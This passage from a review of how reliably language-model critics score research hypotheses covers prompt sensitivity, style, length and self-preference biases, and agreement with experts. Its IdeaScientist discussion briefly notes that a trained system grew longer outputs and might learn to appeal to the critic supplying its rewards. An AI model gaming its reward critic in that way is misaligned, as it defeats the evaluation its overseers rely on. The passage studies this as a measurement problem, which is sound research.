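| "Which is novel?" | 76% | 41% | 58% | 73% |
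| "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" | 81% | 60% | 77% | 79% |

The questions in the last three rows are paraphrases. GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with generated ideas fell from 94% to 41% when the prompt left out the information that reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not novel. The two prompts produced different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one verdict on each of those pairs must be wrong, whether or not the labels are correct. Random error is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because each verdict combined six calls.

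For Claude Opus 4.6, the same change lowered accuracy on human-written ideas from 79% to 58%, because ties rose from 11% to 36% of pairs. The share of pairs in which it chose the wrong idea fell from about 10% to 6%. GPT-5.4's drop is more serious, because with the shorter prompt it chose the generated idea in about half the pairs.

The high scores with the reviewer prompt may not reflect better judgement of novelty. Telling a critic that conference reviewers praised one idea could prompt it to look for the real paper, which is easy if the other idea reads as if a model wrote it. To test whether writing style explained the swings, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas as short research plans in one format. GPT-5.4's accuracy with "Which is novel?" then fell to 22% on pairs with generated ideas and 59% on human-written pairs. Style alone therefore doesn't explain the swings, although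 the content could still reveal which idea came from a real paper.

The best prompt differed between critics. When critics judged single ideas, including generated ones, removing the warnings from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 70.5% to 77.5% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.4% to 70.3%. Supplying related abstracts improved pairwise accuracy for only some critics, and by at most 16 points. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low worsened results by at most 7 points and sometimes improved them.

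Prompt changes can also affect which idea-generating system appears better. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Sonnet 4.5 as one of the critics. Sonnet picked Opus's ideas in 38% of pairs with the reference prompt and in 67% when told that reviewers had judged one idea novel. The GPT critics' figures moved by at most 7 points. A published comparison should therefore report results under several reasonable prompts that have been tested on generated hypotheses like those being compared.

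### Changing the critic

Yagubyan's two critics chose the same answer for 22 of 29 questions, or 76%, although both came from OpenAI. Sunkavalli's larger study compares disagreement between critics with the other sources of variation. Its main part used 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between essays and their topics | 60.2% |
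| Some critics are harsher than others overall | 16.7% |
| Critics disagree about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same critic's scores vary between runs | 7.8% |

The average scores of the harshest and most lenient critics differed by 219 points. If one critic scores every essay, its harshness doesn't change the ranking, but it does change how many essays pass a fixed threshold. Some versions of the ICC ignore constant differences between critics and others count them as error, so a report should name the version it uses. Researchers who discard hypotheses below a set score should use a version that counts these differences as error.

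These shares also show that extra calls improve reliability more when they go to different critics than when they rerun the same one. For ranking essays, a single score from one critic has a reliability of about 0.72, if disagreement between critics counts as error. Averaging five runs of that critic raises it only to 0.78, because averaging doesn't remove the critic's bias for or against particular essays. Averaging one run from each of five critics raises it to 0.93. The exact figures won't apply to hypotheses, because they come from essays that Sunkavalli chose to cover a wide range of quality.

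Sinhahajari and colleagues also recommend using several critics and checking whether they agree. But critics can share a bias, as both of theirs did towards generated questions.

### Human ratings also vary

Researchers often tune critics to match human ratings, which assumes that people would give the same ratings again. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this assumption with 63 researchers at Duke University, who gave 7,938 ratings over two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times.

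The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general rise. Excluding outliers in various ways gave rises of 0.31 to 0.48, and only one of these analyses ruled out zero. So the evidence for a shared drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

There is better evidence that individual ratings are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between rounds was 0.59, and one researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than random error. Ratings of originality were more repeatable than ratings of clarity.

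After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned a critic to predict the ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more. Subtracting each researcher's change on that idea left a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The higher ratings are therefore not evidence that the tuning helped, though it may still have helped a little, especially as nearly half the ideas were the same in both rounds.

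Any critic tuned on one round of ratings learns the raters' lasting preferences along with how generous they happened to be and some of their random error. A change in generosity doesn't affect the ranking but makes a fixed threshold too strict or too lenient. Fitting random error is worse, because it can make the critic rank highly hypotheses that the same people would not prefer again. Averaging two rounds of ratings reduces this error and, by the Spearman-Brown formula, would raise reliability from 0.59 to about 0.74. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in how much weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility, so a critic may learn those weights more reliably than the overall level of the scores.

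Including a few unchanged hypotheses in every round reveals such shifts, and the same method works for critics. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, required about 100.

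## Finding and correcting systematic bias

Repeated scoring doesn't reveal an error that recurs in every run. To find such a bias, researchers can edit hypotheses much as Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims. They can check whether the score changes when they edit something that shouldn't matter, such as the style, and whether it stays the same when they edit the content.

### Writing style

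A critic sees only the text, so it can mistake ambitious wording for an ambitious idea. *HindSight* (2026), which compares scores for research ideas with later publications, found that critics reward novel framing. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that abstracts that explicitly claim novelty got higher average scores in all four main subject groups. But those abstracts may also describe more original research, so a proper test needs to compare scores for the same content written in different styles.

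Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built such a test, SciStyleBench, from the ideas in 600 papers at the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Each idea has 15 versions, which DeepSeek-V3 generated:

- Three are controls: the original text, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change only the style, by making the text wordier, grander, more confident, more insistent on its novelty or more focused on applications.
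- Three change the content. One removes the supporting substance but keeps the persuasive wording, one introduces a logical flaw, and one adds substance.
- Four combine these changes, for example by presenting a hollow idea in visionary language.

Critics scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity under three conditions: with no literature, with papers from a fixed pool for the field, and with 50 papers retrieved for the idea. Each critic made 27,000 evaluations. Two annotators checked 240 of the style-only rewrites and found that 92.5% preserved the content. This fell to 87.5% for rewrites that combined grand framing, novelty claims and applications, so some score changes may have been justified.

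Ji and colleagues use three measures:

| Measure | What it shows | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Style Bias Index | Average size of the score difference between a restyled version and the paraphrase | 0 |
| Substance Recognition Rate | Share of pairs in which the version with better content scores higher | 1 |
| Adversarial Win Rate | Share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive language | 1 |

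The formula for the Style Bias Index subtracts the plain version's score from both of the others, but this has no effect because the subtractions cancel:

|(restyled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)| = |restyled − paraphrase|

The index therefore includes random error. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the scores of two equally good texts will differ by about 0.56 points on average, even if the critic ignores style. Researchers should also calculate the index for two neutral paraphrases, to see how large it is without a change of style.

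Four general-purpose critics averaged 0.566 on the Style Bias Index, 0.504 on substance recognition and 0.554 on adversarial wins. They scored the better content higher only about half the time, although ties counted as failures. Restyling changed clarity scores most, by 1.185 points, which may be partly justified because clarity describes the writing. It also changed feasibility scores by 0.702 points, though style should not affect feasibility, and replaced 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top 30.

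Giving the four critics retrieved papers made their scores more stable but not more accurate. Their average style bias fell from 0.73 without papers to 0.32 with retrieved papers, but substance recognition also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. OpenReviewer, a model trained to write peer reviews, had a style bias of 0.078 with the fixed pool of papers. But it scored zero on the other two measures, probably because it gave nearly every version the same score.

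To correct the bias, Ji and colleagues trained a small model, SciStyleExtractor, to process each idea before the critic does. It identifies the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral writing, and generates an instruction for the critic on what to disregard. For a wordy text, the instruction might be not to reward elaboration. The critic needs no further training. The table shows each measure before and after this step, averaged over the three literature settings.

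| Critic | Style bias | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| All four | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

All four critics became better at recognising substance, but style bias fell only for the two smallest and rose for the other two. The extractor also learned from rewrites like those in the test, so it may do worse on hypotheses written by people or other models.

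Simpler corrections did worse. Asking the critics to consider the influence of style left the averages almost unchanged, at 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. Replacing the trained extractor with a strong general-purpose model to write the notes on style raised adversarial wins to 0.853 but also raised style bias to 0.999, which Ji and colleagues interpret as overcorrection.

Another option is style normalisation, which means rewriting every hypothesis in the same plain format before scoring. Sternlicht and colleagues tried this on research ideas, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell with one of their prompts. Rewriting can remove details that matter, so someone should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

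### Length and technical density

A longer hypothesis gives a critic more details to cite as reasons for a high score. *IdeaScientist* reports training a model with a critic that compared each part of the output with a human reference. The outputs became longer and more elaborate, the average reward rose to about 0.83, and then training repeatedly collapsed. When the critic used a fixed rubric instead, the reward stayed near 0.66.

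Longer texts don't always win, though. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a critic compared 26 research ideas by human authors with versions that a model had written from the same starting point. The model's versions averaged 641 words and the authors' averaged 504, but the critic preferred the authors' on novelty in 19 pairs and the model's in three. The authors' versions may have been better, so this result doesn't rule out a smaller advantage for longer texts.

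To test for length bias, researchers can pad a hypothesis with sentences that only repeat its claim. To test for bias toward technical terms, they can replace plain words with technical synonyms, such as "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". Neither change adds information, so neither should raise the score.

One way to correct for length bias is to give all hypotheses the same word limit. Another is to adjust scores statistically for length, as the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 does. That adjustment could penalise useful detail in hypotheses, since stating an outcome, a comparison and a direction takes extra words.

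A fixed penalty for jargon has a similar problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, compared plausible claims with claims based on specious methods and found that the plausible ones contained fewer technical terms in two subject areas but more in a third. *IdeaScientist* instead tells its critic not to reward "impressive vocabulary, length, or confident phrasing". The paper doesn't report how much this helps, and the weak results from Ji and colleagues' style prompt are a reason for doubt.

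### Self-preference

Self-preference is a critic's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this tendency was related to how well they recognised their own writing. But such a preference isn't necessarily a bias, because the preferred text may be better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noted another problem with the early experiments, that a critic unable to answer a question may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and may pick its own by chance. To control for this, they replaced the critic's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On a set of chatbot questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% probability of being better, only 6.8 points more than it gave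 the other models' answers, so most of that 39.1% was ordinary error. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated favouritism from quality by having critics from four model families compare answers from all four. No critic judged its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting ties as half a win.

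| Family that wrote the answers | Wins with its own family's critic | Average wins with the other critics | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen critic's choices alone overstate its bias towards Qwen's answers. It chose them in 62.0% of their comparisons and the other families' answers in 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. But the other critics also tended to choose Qwen's answers, so less than half of that gap was bias. The Yi critic was also biased towards its own family's answers, but the bias didn't show in its choices because those answers were weaker. It chose them in 49.7% of their comparisons and the other families' answers in 50.1%.

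Critics may favor answers from their own model family partly because those answers are more familiar to them. On average, a critic assigned words or word fragments in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned to those in other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias. The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some older Claude models, and the opposite tendency in Llama 3 8B.

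*IdeaScientist* measures self-preference on research proposals. Suppose a critic gives its own family's proposals an average of 80 points and the other critics give them 74. If the critic's scores across all systems average 4 points higher than the other critics' scores, its excess self-preference is 80 − 74 − 4 = 2 points. By this measure, the main critic, Qwen3.6-27B, had negligible self-preference, less than Claude-4.8 had.

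This makes family favouritism an unlikely explanation for *IdeaScientist*'s results. But Qwen3.6-27B also supplied the training rewards, so the trained system may have learned to appeal to that critic in ways this measure does not detect. The measure may also understate favouritism by GPT-5.4, because the critics GPT-5.4 was compared with included another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The simplest correction is to use a critic from a family that wrote none of the hypotheses. When every available family has contributed, a panel with one critic from each can help. In a panel of four, Gemma's 8.4-point advantage shrinks to 2.1 points and Llama's 3.4 points to about 0.9, so the two advantages largely cancel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel, though their evidence comes from chat answers. *Evaluating LLMs’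 Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024) uses several critics to score scientific ideas, but that doesn't show that a panel removes bias.

A panel of models can't remove a bias that all its members share. In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, the Gemini and DeepSeek critics both rated GPT-5.5's research questions above those from their own models. Both also rated Gemini's questions slightly above DeepSeek's on non-obviousness, by 0.03 and 0.02 points. Self-preference therefore doesn't explain why the critics rated generated questions so highly, and averaging their scores wouldn't have brought the results closer to the experts' ratings.

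### Scores that bunch together

Many critics use only part of the scale, often the upper middle. Schopf and Färber found this pattern in novelty scores, even though 5% of the ideas in their test set deserved a 1 and 12% deserved a 5. *Think-Probe-Respond* found it in six newer critics, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five of the six never correctly gave a 1 or a 5.

One proposed cause is that a critic has nothing to compare the text with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that good chat answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and worse ones only slightly lower, because most answers seem strong on their own. The rubric also affects scores. In *Structure Liberates* (2026), a critic with a strict rubric gave research proposals from one model about 1.7 out of 5 for novelty.

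To test whether a critic bunches its scores, researchers can include hypotheses that clearly belong at the ends of the scale. A claim copied from one of the supplied papers should get the lowest novelty score. If it gets a 3, the bunching comes from the critic rather than from a lack of bad hypotheses. Reporting the share of hypotheses that get the most common score also helps.

Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't fix scores that are bunched too closely together. Sunkavalli found that critics scored the weakest fifth of one set of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Random error in the human scores probably exaggerates these figures, but the correction would still have to differ between weak and strong essays.

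Quantile matching adjusts a critic's scores so that their distribution matches that of expert scores. Suppose experts give 20% of a sample of hypotheses a 2 or lower, while the critic gives 20% a 3 or lower. A critic's 3 then becomes a 2, and the other scores change in the same way. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) studies a version that needs only a small sample of human scores, but doesn't show that it works on hypotheses. The method makes the critic's scores more comparable with human scores, but it can't separate ties. If a critic gives 60 of 100 hypotheses a 4, all 60 will still have the same score afterwards.

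A forced distribution, such as an instruction to give exactly 10% of the hypotheses a 5, breaks ties. But it has the same drawbacks as pairwise comparison that doesn't allow ties, since some of the differences will be arbitrary and the best of a bad batch will still get a 5.

*Think-Probe-Respond* tests a correction on research ideas. Its authors suspected that critics' internal states reflect more differences in novelty than their scores do. After the critic has reasoned about an idea, a simple statistical model trained on ideas with human scores predicts the novelty level from the critic's internal state. The critic then continues its answer from that prediction. The method's macro-F1 was on average 22.3% higher than the best competing method's, and some critics began to identify 1s and 5s correctly.

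Accuracy was still low, with a macro-F1 between 20.0% and 25.2%. Predictions from the critic's internal state at the start of its reasoning already averaged about 20.0%, compared with 22.3% at the end. The statistical model may therefore have learned partly which kinds of ideas reviewers like, and not just what the critic concluded. The method also needs access to that internal state, which most commercial providers don't offer.

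### A small bias audit

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether promotional language affects its critic's verifiability scores. It uses the 0 to 3 rubric from earlier and chooses 12 hypotheses that deserve a 1 because they lack a clear outcome or comparison. It writes three new versions of each, like these:

| Version | Example | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Remote monitoring improves outcomes for heart patients. | 1 |
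| Paraphrase | Outcomes for heart patients improve with remote monitoring. | 1 |
| Promotional | In a breakthrough that opens a new era in cardiology, remote monitoring improves outcomes for heart patients. | 1 |
| Testable | Remote monitoring reduces the days heart patients spend in hospital over a year, compared with clinic visits alone. | 3 |

The critic scores each version four times, in separate conversations, and the laboratory averages the four scores. For each pair, the laboratory then subtracts the original's average from the promotional version's average. In this invented example, the 12 differences are 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0, 0.50, 1.00, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.

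Their mean is 0.38 and their standard deviation is 0.36. The standard error of the mean is 0.36/√12, or about 0.10. For 12 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors on either side of the mean. The 48 scores for each version don't count as 48 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 12 hypotheses. The laboratory does the same for the other versions:

| Change from the original | Correct difference | Mean difference | 95% interval |
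|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.16 |
| Promotional language | 0 | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Testable prediction | 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.15 |

Paraphrasing barely changed the critic's scores, so the promotional language probably caused the increase. Promotional language raised scores about 40% as much as a testable prediction did, and the testable prediction itself raised them less than half as much as it should have.

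The laboratory shouldn't use this critic to compare a system that writes promotionally with one that writes plainly if their average scores differ by less than about 0.6 points, since style alone could explain the gap. Subtracting 0.38 from every promotional hypothesis's score would correct this poorly, because the effect of style ranged from −0.25 to 1.00. The laboratory could instead remove promotional language before scoring, or try a different critic, and then repeat the audit with new hypotheses. It should keep the change only if the effect of style shrinks and the testable versions still score clearly higher.

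## Checking scores against expert judgement

Experts disagree with each other about hypotheses, so a critic's agreement with experts means little unless it is compared with how well the experts agree among themselves. Published comparisons range from near-perfect correlations to accuracy no better than chance, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

### The early correlations

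Qi and colleagues reported correlations of 0.73 to 0.97, far higher than most later ones. They give one figure for each of ten set-ups (a model with a particular kind of prompt) and describe it as the correlation between ChatGPT's average scores and the experts'. They don't state what the scores were averaged over.

They may have averaged each hypothesis's four scores and correlated the averages across hypotheses. The result would then measure agreement on overall quality, but not on novelty or verifiability separately. Or they may have pooled the scores for all four dimensions. In that case, part of the correlation would arise because both the critic and the experts gave higher marks for relevance than for novelty. A critic could produce that part of the correlation by giving every hypothesis a 3 for relevance and a 1 for novelty, without distinguishing between any two hypotheses.

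The number of hypotheses is also unclear. Each set-up's expert averages probably come from 13 hypotheses, although the paper says that three experts evaluated 100 examples, which sounds like 100 per set-up. All 40 averages are multiples of 1/13 after rounding: 1.54 is 20/13, 2.69 is 35/13 and 0.85 is 11/13. Only about one in eight two-decimal numbers fits this pattern, so chance can't explain all 40. The 100 may be the rough total across set-ups, because the paper also mentions a 5% sampling rate, and 5% of the 2,000 hypotheses from ten set-ups is 100. With 13 hypotheses, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.91.

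Across the ten set-ups in the same table, the critic's average scores correlate with the experts' averages at 0.61, with an interval from about 0 to 0.90. The critic and the experts both ranked Llama 2 with five random examples first, but they agreed on little of the order below it.

A larger study soon gave a less favourable result. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write research ideas and to review ideas by people and by a model without knowing the source. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best model critic reached 53%, which was close to the human figure mainly because the reviewers agreed so little with each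 other.

### Comparing a critic with an average of experts

The results in *IdeaScientist* are more encouraging. Its three best critics' scores correlated with the average of two experts' scores at 0.51 to 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 expected of a third expert.

The 0.63 comes from the correlation between the two experts, which was 0.56. Suppose each expert's scores have a variance of 1 and any two experts correlate at ρ. The average of two experts then has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2ρ)/4, or (1 + ρ)/2. A third expert's covariance with that average is ρ, so the third expert's correlation with it is

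ρ / √((1 + ρ)/2)

With ρ = 0.56, this is 0.56/√0.78, or 0.63. For an average of k experts, the formula becomes

ρ / √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

| Experts in the average | Correlation expected from one more expert, if ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| Very many | 0.75 |

A critic that correlates at 0.65 with the average of five experts therefore does worse than a sixth expert would, even though 0.65 is well above 0.56.

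The correction can also be reversed. Multiplying the critics' correlations by √0.78 gives their average correlation with a single expert, 0.45 to 0.52, which can be fairly compared with 0.56. The shortfall is small and may not be real, since the interval for the best critic's 0.59 runs from about 0.37 to 0.75, which includes 0.63. The study is good evidence that critics can rank research proposals usefully, but it can't show whether they match experts.

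### Ratings from 5,259 scientists

Bao and colleagues used far more data, 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had a model extract the puzzle each paper addressed, some factual context and the authors' hypotheses. In their example, the puzzle is why loans are repaid more often when a whole group is liable than when one person is, and the authors' hypothesis is that group members monitor and put pressure on each other. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and context alone. To avoid giving away the answer, Bao and colleagues dropped any puzzle or context with a sentence too similar to the authors' hypothesis.

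They invited 112,101 authors to rate five of these hypotheses for their own paper on scales from 1 to 9. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 (under 5% of those invited) supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled the others in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI, but may have differed in unmeasured ways.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web, acted as critics and rated the same hypotheses with the same rubric. No critic's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The Deep Research system matched the scientists best, and the critics came closest to the scientists when rating a hypothesis's probability of being true. The critics' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation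 by only 0.33 points.

The correlation of 0.35 somewhat understates the critics' ability. Each hypothesis had only one human rater, so that person's random error wasn't averaged out. The correlation also mixes hypotheses rated by different people. If one scientist gives a 7 where another would give a 5, a critic can't predict the difference from the text.

Comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist removes the second problem. Bao and colleagues made 5,000 such pairs and tested the critics on them in two ways. In one test, the critic scored each hypothesis separately, and the one with the higher score counted as its choice. In the other, the critic chose between the two directly.

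| Critic | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct choice | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct choice | 53% | 58% | 60% |

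Gemini's 30% on novelty could come from ties rather than from a tendency to prefer the less novel hypothesis. Critics that give nearly everything the same score produce many ties, and a tie can't match the scientist's preference. If Gemini tied 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right 30% of the time. Other automatic measures that Bao and colleagues tested, such as unusual word combinations and distance in meaning from the background, were also near chance on novelty.

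Direct choice gave better results, but the verdicts were unstable when the question was reworded in a logically equivalent way. A laboratory using the 61% prompt on new hypotheses couldn't be sure of getting 61% again.

Bao and colleagues had no second rater for each hypothesis, so they took their human benchmark from peer review. In 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, when one reviewer scored two papers differently, another reviewer's scores put them in the same order 61.0% of the time. They conclude that existing critics fall below this level. That is true when critics score hypotheses separately, but the Deep Research system equals the benchmark on novelty and probability when it chooses between hypotheses directly. By the conversion given earlier for bell-shaped scores, 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, so the correlation of 0.35, which seems poor, is also close to the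 benchmark.

The comparison is loose, since conference reviewers judge finished papers, mostly in computer science, rather than hypotheses in biology. We don't know how often two biologists would agree about these hypotheses. The results therefore show that critics predict an individual scientist's ratings poorly, but not that another scientist would predict them much better.

### Authors prefer ideas like their own

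Authors know their own papers best, but they also have a stake in them. Bao and colleagues measured how similar each generated hypothesis was to the author's own, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is usually between 0 and 1 for related texts. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, authors rated the hypothesis on average 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses similar to their own, even after accounting for all three ratings.

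An author who has just gathered evidence for a hypothesis has grounds to think that a similar one is probably true, and knows that methods to test it exist. A critic that saw only the puzzle lacks this evidence. Part of the disagreement on these two dimensions therefore comes from what the author knows rather than from poor judgement by the critic.

The authors' novelty scores are harder to defend. The survey defined novelty as how far an idea goes beyond the puzzle and context. Neither included the author's own hypothesis, so an idea's resemblance to it shouldn't have lowered the score. The authors apparently couldn't set aside what they had already thought of. In the lending example, an economist who has spent two years on peer pressure will find another hypothesis about peer pressure stale, while a critic following the rubric might correctly give it a high score.

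Bao and colleagues partly tested this explanation by telling the critics about the scientist's own ideas. The correlations improved slightly in most settings, but none exceeded 0.35. The improvement was not significant for the Deep Research system, whose accuracy on novelty fell in some cases. The correlations should have risen sharply if missing information had caused most of the disagreement. Scientists' attachment to their own ideas therefore probably explains only a small part of the critics' poor results, but it is a good reason to include raters who did not write the source paper.

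### Critics trained on expert ratings

Researchers can train a critic to predict expert ratings instead of prompting a general-purpose model. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model that scored each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability. They trained it to give a higher score to whichever of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, with a wider gap when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

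Bao and colleagues trained the model only on the four pairs of adjacent hypotheses in each ranking of five. When they used all ten possible pairs, the model largely memorised the rankings, reaching about 90% accuracy on the training data but less than 60% on new pairs.

On new pairs in biology, a model trained only on biologists' ratings was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The equivalent social science model reached 64%, 62% and 67%. General-purpose reward models, which predict which chatbot answers people prefer, scored between 47% and 55% across the three dimensions. Models trained on one field did better than a model trained on all fields only where there were enough ratings. In chemistry, which supplied about 3% of the papers, the specialised model was right on 48% of feasibility pairs, compared with 59% for the all-fields model.

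A model can agree with scientists 69% of the time, even though reviewers agree with each other only 61% of the time, because each reviewer's scores contain random error, while a model can learn what many raters have in common without adding such error of its own. If the scientists' ratings were as noisy as the conference reviews, two raters would correlate at 0.34. A model that had learned their shared judgement perfectly would then correlate with any one of them at √0.34, or 0.58, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 70%. On that assumption, the biology model is near the limit of what anyone could achieve on novelty, but its higher agreement does not make it a better judge of novelty than biologists are.

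The training data also limit what the critic can learn. Every hypothesis came from a language model, and all 26 models proposed null hypotheses (that two things are unrelated, for instance) less often than people do. A critic trained on these hypotheses gets few null examples and may misjudge them. Its training ratings also came from authors who rated ideas like their own as less novel. Using the critic to choose hypotheses could reproduce that tendency unnoticed, because it would still predict similar authors' ratings accurately.

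### Pairs of safety proposals

Stronger models than the critics in that study were already available when it appeared. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested 19 newer models on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question.

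The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
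| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and overall agreement fell slightly afterwards. Agreement was clearly better, at 68%, only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. That figure is based on 65 comparisons, so the improvement over the 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion could easily be chance. The evidence that discussion and filtering by confidence together improve agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that discussion adds much to filtering alone.

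Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems. In another 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussion may not settle these disagreements, and there may be no correct answer for a critic to find.

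The final benchmark contains only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

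The best critic, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. If the 92 pairs were independent, the standard error of the 60% accuracy would be √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because many pairs share a proposal.

Picking the best of 19 models also makes the result look better than it is. If all 19 had guessed independently at random, the expected top score would be about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computation for reasoning. Its accuracy rose similarly, from 46% to 58%, when it scored the proposals one at a time. The gap between 60% and the human 77% is about two and a half standard errors, so the conclusion that critics did worse than researchers is fairly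 safe, although the order of the models is not.

Fable 5 had an accuracy of 60% on all 92 pairs of proposals and 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. That is about 55 correct answers overall and about 51 on the 74 pairs, so it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Those 18 pairs are the most like the choice a laboratory faces when it ranks candidates for one topic.

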